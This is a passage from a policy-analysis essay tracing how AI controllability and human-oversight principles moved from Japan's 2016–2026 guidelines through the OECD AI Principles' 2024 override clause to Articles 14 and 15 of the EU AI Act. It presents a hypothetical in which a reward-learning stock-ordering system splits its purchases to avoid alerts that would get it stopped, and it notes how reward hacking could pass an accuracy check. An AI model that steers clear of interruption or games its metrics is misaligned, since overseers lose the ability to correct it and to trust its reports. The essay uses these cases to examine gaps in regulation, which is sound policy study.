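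Staff proposed that the guidelines exclude any AI that could not connect to a network and any research inside a sealed laboratory. A developer would have had to be ready to comply only by the time the system left the laboratory. These exclusions make sense if the danger spreads through the network, but less so if it lies in what a capable system might do to get out.

### What the principle asked of developers

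Kozuka writes that, under the controllability principle, developers should verify and validate a system before putting it to use. They should also consider human supervision and countermeasures such as shutting the system down or cutting it off from the network.

Suppose a company builds a system to run a city's traffic lights, and its specification forbids green lights in two crossing directions at once. Verification means checking that the system never breaks this rule. Validation means checking that ambulances can get through, which the specification may not cover. Supervision means having someone watch the junctions once the system is live. If the system goes wrong, the operators can turn it off or disconnect it, and the lights return to fixed timers.

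The transparency principle used a similar word, "verifiability", in a different sense. Under it, developers should pay attention to "the verifiability of inputs/outputs of AI systems" and to whether anyone can explain a system's judgments. Kozuka takes this to include checking afterwards how a self-learning system came to cause harm, even if it learned the harmful behaviour after the developer finished the initial code. In the traffic example, investigators would want records that show why the lights changed just before a crash. A system could pass every test in advance without keeping such records, or record in full a failure that nobody had tested for.

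The guidelines contained both meanings of verification that policy writers tend to conflate. "Verification and validation in advance" pairs the two terms as engineers do. "Verifiability" is closer to an audit trail that someone other than the developer can use.

The controllability principle still added little, because the commentary also recommended verification and validation under safety and security. Only supervision and the off switch were distinctive. Kozuka's account does not mention the problem Orseau and Armstrong were studying at the time, which is that interrupting a learning system can change what it learns. The off switch in the guidelines is the kind used on ordinary machines, which have no incentive to avoid being switched off.

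### Kozuka's reading

Kozuka calls the guidelines *state-induced self-regulation*, in which a government prompts an industry to regulate itself. Sometimes the industry writes detailed rules under a power granted by statute, or commits itself to one interpretation of a statute, but AI had no statute yet. According to Kozuka, officials feared an early law would stifle the technology but still wanted the public to trust it. He contrasts the guidelines with the Asilomar principles, which academics and industry leaders drew up privately.

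The guidelines leave out liability and enforcement. If the traffic-light company skips validation and an ambulance gets stuck, they don't settle whether the omission makes the company liable. Kozuka thinks the drafters did not want to prejudge that question. He also warns that the guidelines' emphasis on explanation could imply that a developer who has explained how a system works has done enough, and that the user bears the risk from then on.

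All nine principles address developers, so Kozuka suggests that the state may have got involved to offer them a *safe harbour*. Following the guidelines could show that a developer had acted in good faith, even though it might not exempt the developer from liability.

The consultation paper gives this some support. Staff suggested voluntary third-party certification and reduced liability for accidents involving AI that met the principles. However, the reduced liability was for users, to encourage them to choose such systems, so developers would have benefited only indirectly. Kozuka finds nothing about enforcement in the guidelines, so these ideas seem to have gone no further. He appears on the later list of conference members, which makes him well informed but perhaps not entirely detached.

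Kozuka's last point is about bureaucratic rivalry. The conference was an informal body under the ministry's research institute, so it could discuss self-driving cars and medicine, which belonged to other ministries. Japanese officials have traditionally thought it indecent to enter another agency's territory. The transport and health ministries had their own study groups on AI. More importantly, the whole Cabinet had adopted a different vision, "Society 5.0", which the Cabinet Office was in charge of. In April 2018 the Cabinet Office set up its own group to write AI principles, with the ministry's guidelines as material for discussion. Kozuka expected the group to produce a "more or less similar set of rules".

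### Did the OECD's principles come from Japan?

Yoshinaga writes that Japan's eight principles "were reflected in the OECD AI principles adopted in 2019". Her footnote cites a report by the ministry's own conference, which has an interest in the claim, so it needs checking against other evidence, starting with the strongest.

There is little sign that the OECD reused the wording of Japan's guidelines verbatim. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD's in June 2019. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* lists the headings, and controllability is not among them. Transparency, security, safety and accountability are on both the Japanese and the OECD lists, but they are on almost every other list of AI principles too, so the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing. "Explainability" is slightly better evidence, since Kozuka thought it a strange word in 2018,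 but AI researchers were already using it.

The OECD acknowledges Japan in its *AISIS outcomes*, where a timeline of the OECD's AI work starts with the April 2016 meeting. The OECD thereby credits the meeting with starting the work, but does not credit the eight principles with supplying the text.

The best evidence of Japan's role is an account by Karine Perset of the OECD at an Internet Governance Forum session, transcribed in the IGF's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She said that the OECD's work on AI began after the 2016 meeting, and that Japan encouraged the organisation to analyse the subject and hold events. Those events produced broad agreement that governments needed high-level principles. Perset worked for the organisation that Japan was trying to influence, so she had less reason than the ministry to exaggerate Japan's role.

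People from the ministry's group also had a chance to pass on their ideas. Kozuka reports that two members of the conference presented the draft guidelines in October 2017 at a symposium that the OECD and the ministry co-sponsored. But the OECD then set up its own expert group, in which Japan was one of many participants. Its members came from about twenty governments as well as business, unions and civil society, and the OECD's list of participants has a South Korean vice-minister, Wonki Min, as chair.

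Similarity to later OECD texts is even weaker evidence of Japanese influence than usual here, because the Japanese drafters had already copied from the OECD. The Takamatsu handout refers to the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security. In the consultation paper, ministry staff took the layout of each principle, a rule followed by an explanation, from OECD guidelines on security and cryptography. They also planned where the text would go if it became an annex to an OECD recommendation. A text written to fit the OECD's format would resemble later OECD texts whether or not it influenced them.

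Japan probably did a lot to get AI principles onto the OECD's agenda, but the evidence that it supplied their content is weak, and there is almost none that it supplied anything on controllability. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the ministry was a norm entrepreneur that found the right organisation to work through but then lost its say over the wording.

### Back in Japan

Kozuka's forecast of a similar set of rules was wrong about controllability. The Cabinet Office's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, from March 2019, have seven headings, none of them controllability: human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined heading for fairness, accountability and transparency. The audience also changed. The 2017 guidelines told developers how to build AI, while the 2019 text, in Digital Watch's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, calls for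 an "AI-Ready Society" and for redesigning society "in every way".

Controllability was no longer listed as a separate principle, but some of it may have survived under human-centricity. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, summarizes human-centricity as preventing people from abusing machines or depending on them, and adds "controllability of machines" in brackets.

Companies now use the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry first issued in 2024 by merging three older sets of guidelines, including the 2017 draft. The guidelines list controllability as one bullet under safety. Under it, companies should ensure that humans can control AI "as necessary", through monitoring and "handling" that suit the system and the severity of possible harm. The verb is again "ensure",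 as in 2016, but the bullet does not mention shutdown or disconnection.

The guidelines treat verifiability more fully than controllability, giving it its own subheading under transparency. There it means keeping logs, as far as possible, of training, of inputs and outputs, and of the grounds for a system's decisions. This turns the audit-trail meaning from 2017 into a task that a company can assign to somebody. The ministries suggest that companies decide how long to keep the logs based on how useful they would be for finding the causes of accidents and settling who is responsible.

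The same guidelines also use "alignment" to mean adjusting a model to fit human intentions and values, and treat it as part of a developer's work after initial training. "Loss of control" appears in their advice on reducing risk, where the example is "loss of control of a linked robot". Debates about frontier models use the same phrase, but the example here suggests an industrial machine out of control.

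| Text | Controllability | Verification and verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Takamatsu handout, April 2016 | One of eight principles; "ensuring" | Ability to "explain and verify" behaviour, under transparency |
| Draft guidelines, July 2017 | One of nine principles; "pay attention to" | Verification and validation in advance; verifiable inputs and outputs, under transparency |
| Social Principles, March 2019 | Not a heading | Not a heading |
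| Guideline under the AI Promotion Act, December 2025 | Absent | "Post-hoc verifiability", under transparency |
| *AI Guidelines for Business*, March 2026 | One bullet under safety; "ensure" | Keeping logs, under transparency |

The demotion happened partly because Japan was aligning its texts with foreign ones. The ministries say they restructured the Social Principles to match foreign principles, including the OECD's. Ichikawa argues that Japan's AI strategy prioritizes *interoperability*, meaning that different countries' rules work together, over reducing risks at home. If he is right, Japan had little reason to keep a principle that had not been widely adopted abroad. Alignment can't be the whole explanation, since the Cabinet Office had dropped the heading two months before the OECD adopted its principles.

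### A law without duties

Binding rules briefly looked possible in 2024. In February, a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. Ichikawa thinks the main motive was to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it has been in full effect since September. The Act created a headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan and guidelines. Ministries can ask companies for information, study cases of misuse and give advice. Companies have a responsibility to cooperate, but the Act has no penalties and, according to Ichikawa, no new regulation. On the three scales of Abbott and colleagues, the Act binds the government more than anyone else, is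 not very precise about how to build AI, and delegates the power to request information and give advice but not to punish.

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), which the Act called for, is also voluntary and has no principle of controllability. Under it, a human should make the final decision on the "scope and conditions" for using AI, but that decision is about where to use a system and may not help anyone stop one. The guideline mentions shutdown only as a security risk that an attacker could cause, whereas in 2017 shutdown was a safeguard.

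The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, endorsed the draft guidelines' voluntary approach in its *「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針（案）」に対する意見書* (2025), but complained that companies had only about a week to comment. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of "Japan's AI Basic Plan"* (2026) gives the government's aim as making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country".

Ichikawa explains this partly by culture. He argues that Japanese people do not share the West's fear of very advanced AI because they have friendly robots and a religious tradition in which all things have a spirit. I don't put much weight on that argument.

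Kozuka found no trace of Japanese culture in the 2017 guidelines, although one member had suggested adding something distinctively Japanese. Japan also has binding rules for AI where the dangers are familiar. Yoshinaga notes that firms using high-speed trading algorithms must register and manage their risks, and highly automated cars may use public roads only under certain conditions. Some of these rules limit what a machine may do unsupervised, but all of them grew out of financial and traffic law, and neither Yoshinaga nor Ichikawa traces them to the 2016 principles.

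Ichikawa's other reasons are more convincing. Japan's legal system makes it hard to regulate a technology before it has caused harm, and most companies follow government guidelines anyway. Yoshinaga agrees that most companies comply, and adds that they fear for their reputation and know stricter rules could follow. But Ichikawa concedes that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and do nothing about malicious users.

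Public purchasing is the most likely way for controllability to become binding in Japan. In 2017, ministry staff suggested that the government base its conditions for buying AI on the principles. In May 2025, the Digital Agency issued rules for government purchases of generative AI. According to Yoshinaga, these rules apply the common principles of the business guidelines throughout procurement and contracting. The controllability bullet is one of those common principles. If a supplier's contract included it, the supplier would be legally bound to meet it, but only for that customer.

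Yoshinaga suggests reviving controllability as a separate principle now that AI systems are becoming more autonomous. One supporter of the idea, Koichi Takahashi, is close to the drafting. He heads the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese organisation, and sits on the conference's AI governance panel with staff of Google, Amazon's cloud business and SoftBank, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2025). *On the Controllability of AGI* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2025) examines controllability for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Haas would expect a researcher in Takahashi's position to bring the idea back. However, when the ministries revised the business guidelines in March 2026, they left the bullet on controllability unchanged, as a marked-up comparison from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications shows.

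## Switching systems off in the OECD principles

In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles that had no counterpart to Japan's controllability principle. In May 2024 it added part of the idea, in a clause on overriding, repairing and decommissioning AI systems. The clause calls for a way to stop a system but does not cover whether the system has a reason to avoid being stopped. By then, legislators had taken up a different part of the OECD's text, its definition of an AI system.

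### Who wrote the 2019 text

The OECD's committee on digital policy decided in May 2018 to form an expert group. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group had more than fifty members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at MIT and once in Dubai. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft and approved it in mid-March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May.

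The OECD's list of participants includes policy staff from AI companies, among them Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who had co-written the post about the boat-racing program, and Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's ethics unit. The list includes nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had both sent comments to the White House in 2016. Osamu Sudoh, who chaired the conference behind Japan's guidelines, was also a member, so Japan had a chance to argue for controllability.

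The list does not show who argued for what. USCIB, an American business association, reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" the Recommendation, but a lobby has reason to tell its members it was influential. The expert group's contribution to the vocabulary is better documented. The OECD's abstract of the group's paper highlights a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life cycle. Two subgroups worked on those topics.

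One member of the expert group, Marc Rotenberg, did support a shutdown rule. He headed the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group. In November 2018, while the experts were still meeting, he urged OECD governments to endorse a set of civil-society guidelines, The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) (EPIC, 2018). The last guideline is a "Termination Obligation". According to the explanatory memorandum, the obligation presumes that systems must stay within human control, and that institutions should terminate a system if this is no longer possible. The memorandum lists Japan's guidelines among its references.

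The termination rule did not get into the OECD's text, but another of the guidelines, the "Right to a Human Determination", may have. The OECD's principle on human-centred values called for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The phrase "human determination" is unusual, and one of its advocates was present for the OECD's discussions. This is fairly good evidence of borrowing, though two shared words could be a coincidence. Either way, human control entered the 2019 principles as a matter of rights. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two people in the expert group, paraphrased the safeguard as "enabling human intervention where necessary".

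### Principle 1.4 before and after

Safety has its own principle, number 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety". Only its opening clause stayed in place in 2024.

| Clause | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4(a) | Systems should work appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions, without "unreasonable safety risk" | The same, with "safety and/or security risks" |
| 1.4(b) | AI actors should ensure traceability of datasets, processes and decisions | Mechanisms should exist so that people can override, repair or decommission systems; traceability moves to principle 1.5, accountability |
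| 1.4(c) | AI actors should manage risk systematically in every phase of a system's life | Mechanisms should bolster "information integrity" where technically feasible, while respecting freedom of expression; risk management moves to 1.5 and gains detail |

The new clause (b) applies when systems "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". This wording covers both a chatbot that swears at customers and a system that nobody can control. Of the three remedies, overriding a system means replacing one of its decisions with a person's, repairing it means fixing it and returning it to use, and decommissioning it means retiring it. The clause adds that this should happen "safely", because cutting off a system that is flying an aircraft could be worse than leaving it on.

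The two clauses that moved are addressed to "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone with an active role in a system's life cycle. The override clause is worded "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate", without specifying who should provide them. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on another company's model and runs it on a third company's servers, each of the three companies could assume that the stop mechanism is someone else's responsibility.

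The OECD also rewrote its definition of the AI system lifecycle. In 2019 one phase was "verification and validation", a pair of terms from engineering. The current version has "test, evaluate, verify and validate", and it lists "retire/decommission" as a separate phase. In the principle on human rights, "human agency and oversight" replaced "human determination".

### What prompted the override clause

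The clause can be traced to an April 2024 report to ministers on how governments were implementing the principles (OECD, 2024). The report noted discussions of the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom had hosted the previous November. In light of those discussions, it suggested that principle 1.4 could mention mechanisms for overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems. Ministers adopted nearly the same words on 3 May, with "as appropriate" and "safely" added.

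The Digital Policy Committee, which had prepared the 2019 text, made the proposal through its working party on AI governance. The report does not identify the government or official that first suggested the clause.

This is explicit citation, the second-strongest grade of evidence, but the source cited is a summit, not research. Researchers may also have influenced the text more directly. Stuart Russell, who had made control one of four research priorities in 2015, co-chaired the OECD's new group on the future of AI, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). His role shows only that he had an opportunity to influence the text.

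There is little sign that governments in general were demanding the clause. When the OECD asked them about the main risks of advanced AI, most picked disinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and bias and safety were also prominent. Three governments added other risks, but none added loss of control. However, only seven governments answered that question, and they chose from a prepared list. Answers to a separate question on policy priorities did show support for aligning AI systems' objectives with human values.

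The OECD then described the revision as if loss of control had played no part in it. *Evolving with innovation*, a blog post by OECD staff, says the principles address tangible risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The post carries a disclaimer that it gives its authors' views, but it is consistent with the clause, which never mentions loss of control. A government that dismisses fears of losing control can still agree that faulty products need an off switch. This is another case of Acharya's grafting and pruning, this time inside an international organisation. The drafters attached a new worry to familiar ideas about product safety and left the worry itself out of the text.

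### A working stop button that nobody presses

A system can fully comply with the OECD's clause and still fail Orseau and Armstrong's standard for interruptibility, which is that being stopped should not distort what an agent learns.

Suppose a wholesaler trains an AI system to order its stock. The system earns 80 points for a full day's work. Whenever it places an order above £10,000, a supervisor gets an alert, and after one alert in five she stops the system for the rest of the day. Her stop button always works. Engineers can repair the system, and the company has a tested plan for retiring it.

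The system needs £50,000 of stock. It can place one large order or six small ones. With the small orders, it loses 5 points to extra delivery charges but sets off no alert. If it places the large order, there is a one-in-five chance that the supervisor stops the system before it has earned anything.

| Choice | Expected points if a stop costs the system its reward | Points if stops had no effect on reward |
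|---|---|---|
| One large order | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 80 |
| Six small orders | 80 − 5 = 75 | 75 |

A system that learns from its reward will split the order. Without the stops, it would have placed the large order. The prospect of being stopped has therefore changed its behaviour, so it fails the researchers' standard. It has learned to avoid situations in which the supervisor would press the button, including those in which the order was a mistake, but it has not disabled the button or disobeyed anyone.

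A defender of the OECD's wording could reply that mechanisms have to "ensure" that people can override a system, so a system that resists would breach the principle. That reply works for a system that blocks the command, but much less clearly for this case, in which the supervisor can override every order but has no reason to.

Removing the incentive is not enough either, because if thousands of people downloaded a model that was entirely indifferent to being stopped, nobody could switch off every copy. That model would meet the researchers' standard but not the OECD's. A regulator would want both a stop mechanism and a system indifferent to being stopped, but the mechanism is far easier to inspect, since checking the incentive takes an experiment. In the wholesaler's case, testers could retrain the system without the stops and see whether it went back to placing large orders.

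The OECD has not explained the clause in that kind of detail. Its web page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, quotes the new text, but the rationale below it still explains traceability and risk management, the two provisions that moved elsewhere.

### Who signed up, and to which version

By December 2023 the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had adhered to the Recommendation. The European Union became the 47th adherent in May 2024. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). Countries may have motives for joining besides agreement with the principles, since the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists adherence as a condition for new members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum.

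The G20's endorsement in June 2019 included China, which was not among the 47 adherents to the Recommendation, but it came five years before the override clause was added. Of the two states that matter most for frontier models, only the United States has adhered to the Recommendation that now contains the clause.

Adhering to the principles creates no legal duty. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science and technology, told Japan Spotlight in March 2024 that the organisation had no formal enforcement mechanism and relied on peer review and transparency. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the override clause rates close to zero for obligation and delegation, and low for precision because it includes the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "as needed". Some governments told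 the OECD that their main difficulty with the principles was turning them into practical measures.

### Why the definition became law

The OECD's definition of an AI system had much more success in becoming law. The 2019 version defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD revised the definition on 8 November 2023, six months before the rest of the text. Under the new version, a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and its objectives may be "explicit or implicit". The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that binds the states that join it, both adopted the revised definition.

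Removing "human-defined" brought the definition closer to how safety researchers describe AI systems. The old wording assumed that people set a system's objectives, which fits less well when a system pursues a goal that nobody chose, as the boat-racing program did. But the OECD cites technical accuracy and generative AI as its reasons for the revision, so the similarity is weak evidence that safety research influenced it.

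The comparison with the override clause is a little unfair, because a definition only settles which systems a law covers, and other articles impose the duties. That is also the simplest explanation for the definition's success, since every AI law needs a definition but can omit a shutdown rule. A shared definition also helps companies that sell in several countries, and Sheehan gave common terminology as a way to make different countries' rules work together. Scope can still be contentious because it decides who gets regulated, but governments can agree on a broad definition and argue about the duties separately.

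The definition was also ready to copy. Experts had worked on it since 2018, and the OECD published an explanatory memorandum for the new version. But to use the override clause, a legislator would have to write a new rule, deciding who must provide the mechanism, how fast it must work and what counts as undue harm.

Existing laws supported the provisions that the override clause displaced more than the clause itself. In *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) matched 74 requirements from AI rules around the world to the principles. When risk management moved to the accountability principle, that principle's share of the requirements rose to 32 percent and principle 1.4's share fell.

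Timing may matter more than any of this. The Council of Europe finished negotiating its convention in March 2024, and the AI Act was in the last stages of adoption by April, so the override clause came too late to influence either. The EU did not need it anyway, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already included the Article 14 duty to let people stop high-risk systems.

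## Human oversight and robustness from EU guidelines to the AI Act

The duty to let people stop a high-risk system came from the EU's own soft law. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which set out seven voluntary requirements. Two of them, "human agency and oversight" and "technical robustness and safety", became Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but no developer has to comply with either article before December 2027.

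### Four texts in five years

The expert group had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. It described three ways of overseeing an AI system. A person can intervene in each decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide whether and when to use it. The group added that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing it needs. For robustness, it wanted systems to resist attack, have a fallback plan, be accurate and give reproducible results. The guidelines ended with a list of questions for developers, including whether the system had a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely.

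In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on whether to legislate. By then, more than 350 organisations had tried out the list of questions. They reported that existing law already covered several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover human oversight, which left a gap that new legislation could fill. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

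| Text | Human oversight | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2019 | Three ways of overseeing a system; a question about a stop button | Resist attack, have a fallback, be accurate and reproducible |
| White paper, 2020 | Depends on the case: a person approves a refusal of benefits in advance, reviews a refused credit card afterwards, or stops a driverless car | Be accurate, or at least report accuracy correctly; cope with errors; resist manipulation |
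| Proposal, 2021 | Overseers can fully understand the system, guard against over-reliance, and interpret, override and stop it | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; resilience to errors; measures against feedback loops |
| Act, 2024 | The same abilities, where proportionate; overseers need a proper understanding of the relevant limits; stopping leaves the system in a safe state | The same, but only as much resilience as possible; the Commission is to encourage benchmarks |

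The wording became binding and slightly softer in the last step. Replacing "full" understanding with "proper" understanding was probably sensible, since nobody fully understands a large neural network.

The evidence that the guidelines influenced the Act is very strong. The Commission commissioned the guidelines and proposed the Act, whose recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) name the guidelines and set out all seven requirements. It is less clear what the guidelines took from safety research. One of the 52 experts, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk, so he could have brought in ideas from the field, but his membership does not show that he did.

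The guidelines also drew attention abroad. Harrison (2024), in *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics*, compared EU and US documents from 2018 to 2023 and found that the American approach had moved substantially towards the European one, especially on the idea of "trustworthy AI", which Harrison attributes to emulation and competition. But the United States adopted no binding framework, so the content of the norm alone cannot explain why it became binding in Europe.

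### What the two articles require

The Act applies these articles to "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Most duties fall on the *provider*, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the *deployer*, who uses it.

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a retailer buys it. Under Article 14 the software company has to design the tool so that the retailer's recruiters can:

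- understand what it does badly (it may misjudge people with career breaks, for example) and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the scores correctly;
- disregard or reverse a ranking, or decide not to use the tool at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, so that applications go to a person instead of disappearing.

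These duties concern the tool's design, so it may still comply even if the recruiters accept every ranking without reading any CVs. The retailer, however, has its own duty to assign oversight to competent people. The most precise rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

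Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. It must also protect the system against attacks such as *data poisoning*, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data, and *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake.

A separate rule covers systems that keep learning after sale, because their outputs can become inputs. Suppose the retailer gets 100 applicants from each of two equally good groups, A and B, in every hiring round, and has 100 interviews to give. By chance, the tool first gives 60 interviews to group A and 40 to group B. The retailer hires half of those interviewed, 30 from A and 20 from B. The tool counts everyone else as a failure, including people nobody interviewed, so group A appears to have a 30 percent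 success rate and group B a 20 percent rate. If the tool then allocates interviews in proportion to each group's previous share multiplied by its apparent success rate, group A gets 69 interviews in the next round and 84 in the round after that.

A recruiter looking at one ranking would see nothing wrong, so the power under Article 14 to override it would not help much. The provider has to look for the problem in the totals across many rankings.

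### Which parts came from safety research

Article 15 draws more on technical research on AI than Article 14 does. The terms "data poisoning" and "adversarial examples" come from research on machine learning security, and are distinctive enough to be good evidence of borrowing. That field overlaps with AI safety, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had made security one of their four topics in 2015. "Feedback loop" is an old engineering term that researchers on algorithmic bias had applied to problems like the one in the hiring example.

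Most of Article 14 comes from other sources. European machinery law required emergency stops long before the guidelines, and the concern with foreseeable misuse also comes from product safety. The power to reverse a decision resembles the right in EU data protection law to have a person review certain fully automated decisions. Psychologists were studying automation bias in pilots in the 1990s.

Research on interruptibility had no visible influence on the Act. Article 14 requires a working stop function but does not require a learning system to be indifferent to being stopped, so the wholesaler's ordering system that split its orders to avoid alerts could pass. Reward hacking is also missing from the Act, and Article 15's accuracy requirement might even hide it. If the provider measures accuracy by how often recruiters accept the tool's top choice, a tool that has learned to match recruiters'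 prejudices will look very accurate.

This fits Acharya's account of localisation well. The Commission grafted new concerns about AI onto the way the EU already regulated toys and lifts. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft technical standard for the Act, describes the law as regulating AI "through the product safety system established under the New Legislative Framework". That framework, the EU's common method for product rules, also changed what "verification" means.

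### How verification became conformity assessment

Under the New Legislative Framework, legislators write only the essential requirements and leave the technical detail to others.

1. The Act sets a general requirement, such as an appropriate level of robustness.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards that give the requirement technical content. A standard that they adopt in response to such a request is a *harmonised standard*.
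3. The Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Once the Commission has cited a standard, a provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements that the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, presents this as the standards' main legal effect.
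5. Before selling the system, the provider completes a *conformity assessment*, a documented check that the system meets the requirements, and signs a declaration to that effect.

Providers don't have to use the standards, but those that don't must work out for themselves how to show that their systems' robustness is "appropriate".

Conformity assessment is close to verification in the engineers' sense, with the standard serving as the specification. It is often not verification in the policy sense, because the company that sells a hiring tool, for example, does its own assessment. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. AI in products such as medical devices follows that product's procedure, which may include an outside assessor. National authorities can investigate any high-risk system once it is on the market.

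There is little validation at this stage. A hiring tool could meet every clause of a standard and still be unfit for any retailer to use. The Commission's review in step 3 is a kind of validation, but only of the standard, not the tool.

| Dimension | Guidelines, 2019 | Articles 14 and 15, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | None | High: fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company |
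| Precision | Low: broad aims and a list of questions | Low to moderate: a list of abilities, but "appropriate" levels with no numbers |
| Delegation | None: companies assess themselves | High: authorities and courts enforce the rules, and standards bodies write the detail |

Obligation and delegation increased substantially, but precision only slightly. Legislators left most of the detail to standards that did not exist when they passed the Act, so what the Act requires depends heavily on those standards.

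### Can anyone measure these properties?

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, objected that regulation in the EU, the United States and China relied on technical tools that did not yet exist. For example, the EU expected developers to deal with bias in their data, although there was no generally accepted way to turn fairness into a technical specification. They also doubted that existing evaluations measured what they were supposed to. They warned that a requirement nobody can meet may burden smaller companies without making products safe.

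Their EU examples come from other parts of the Act, but the objection applies at least as well to Article 15. Robustness has no unit of measurement, and if a provider tests the hiring tool against a hundred known attacks, a good result means only that those hundred failed. Article 14 raises a different difficulty because it depends on what the recruiter is thinking.

Professor Moore, who represents European trade unions on the standards committee, points out in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Inside the Black Box* (2025) that the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Nobody can calculate the probability of a hazard that nobody has foreseen. Better tests would address the concern raised by Reuel and colleagues, but not this one. Moore also worries about "strategic ambiguity", where vague rules leave companies to settle the hard questions themselves.

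The usual reply is that standards will supply the detail the law leaves out, much as courts did for the Sherman Act. Legislators set the goal, engineers work out how to measure progress towards it, and the standards can change as the science improves without a new vote in parliament.

The draft standard on human oversight gives this reply some support. Its table of contents, published in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, the German standards institute, lists separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. These follow Article 14 almost verb by verb. Separate clauses cover how quickly people need to react, testing for automation bias, and cases in which a person cannot technically intervene in real time. The last of these is a real problem for fast systems, and the Act's stop button does not solve it.

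But the reply also assumes that the standards will arrive and that they will measure the right things. So far there is only one, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard supports Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its work, and a provider with excellent procedures can still have a fragile product.

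The standards closest to Articles 14 and 15 are further behind:

- *Human oversight.* The German public consultation on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN.
- *Cybersecurity.* CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) went out for consultation in May.
- *Accuracy.* The German project for this standard began only in August, as DIN records.
- *Robustness.* In a July list of major projects, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government, has no European standard with robustness in its title. The list covers only about half of the committee's projects, so there may be one, and an international series on the robustness of neural networks already exists.

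The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the revised deadline as August 2025, while a presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates for nearly all the standards.

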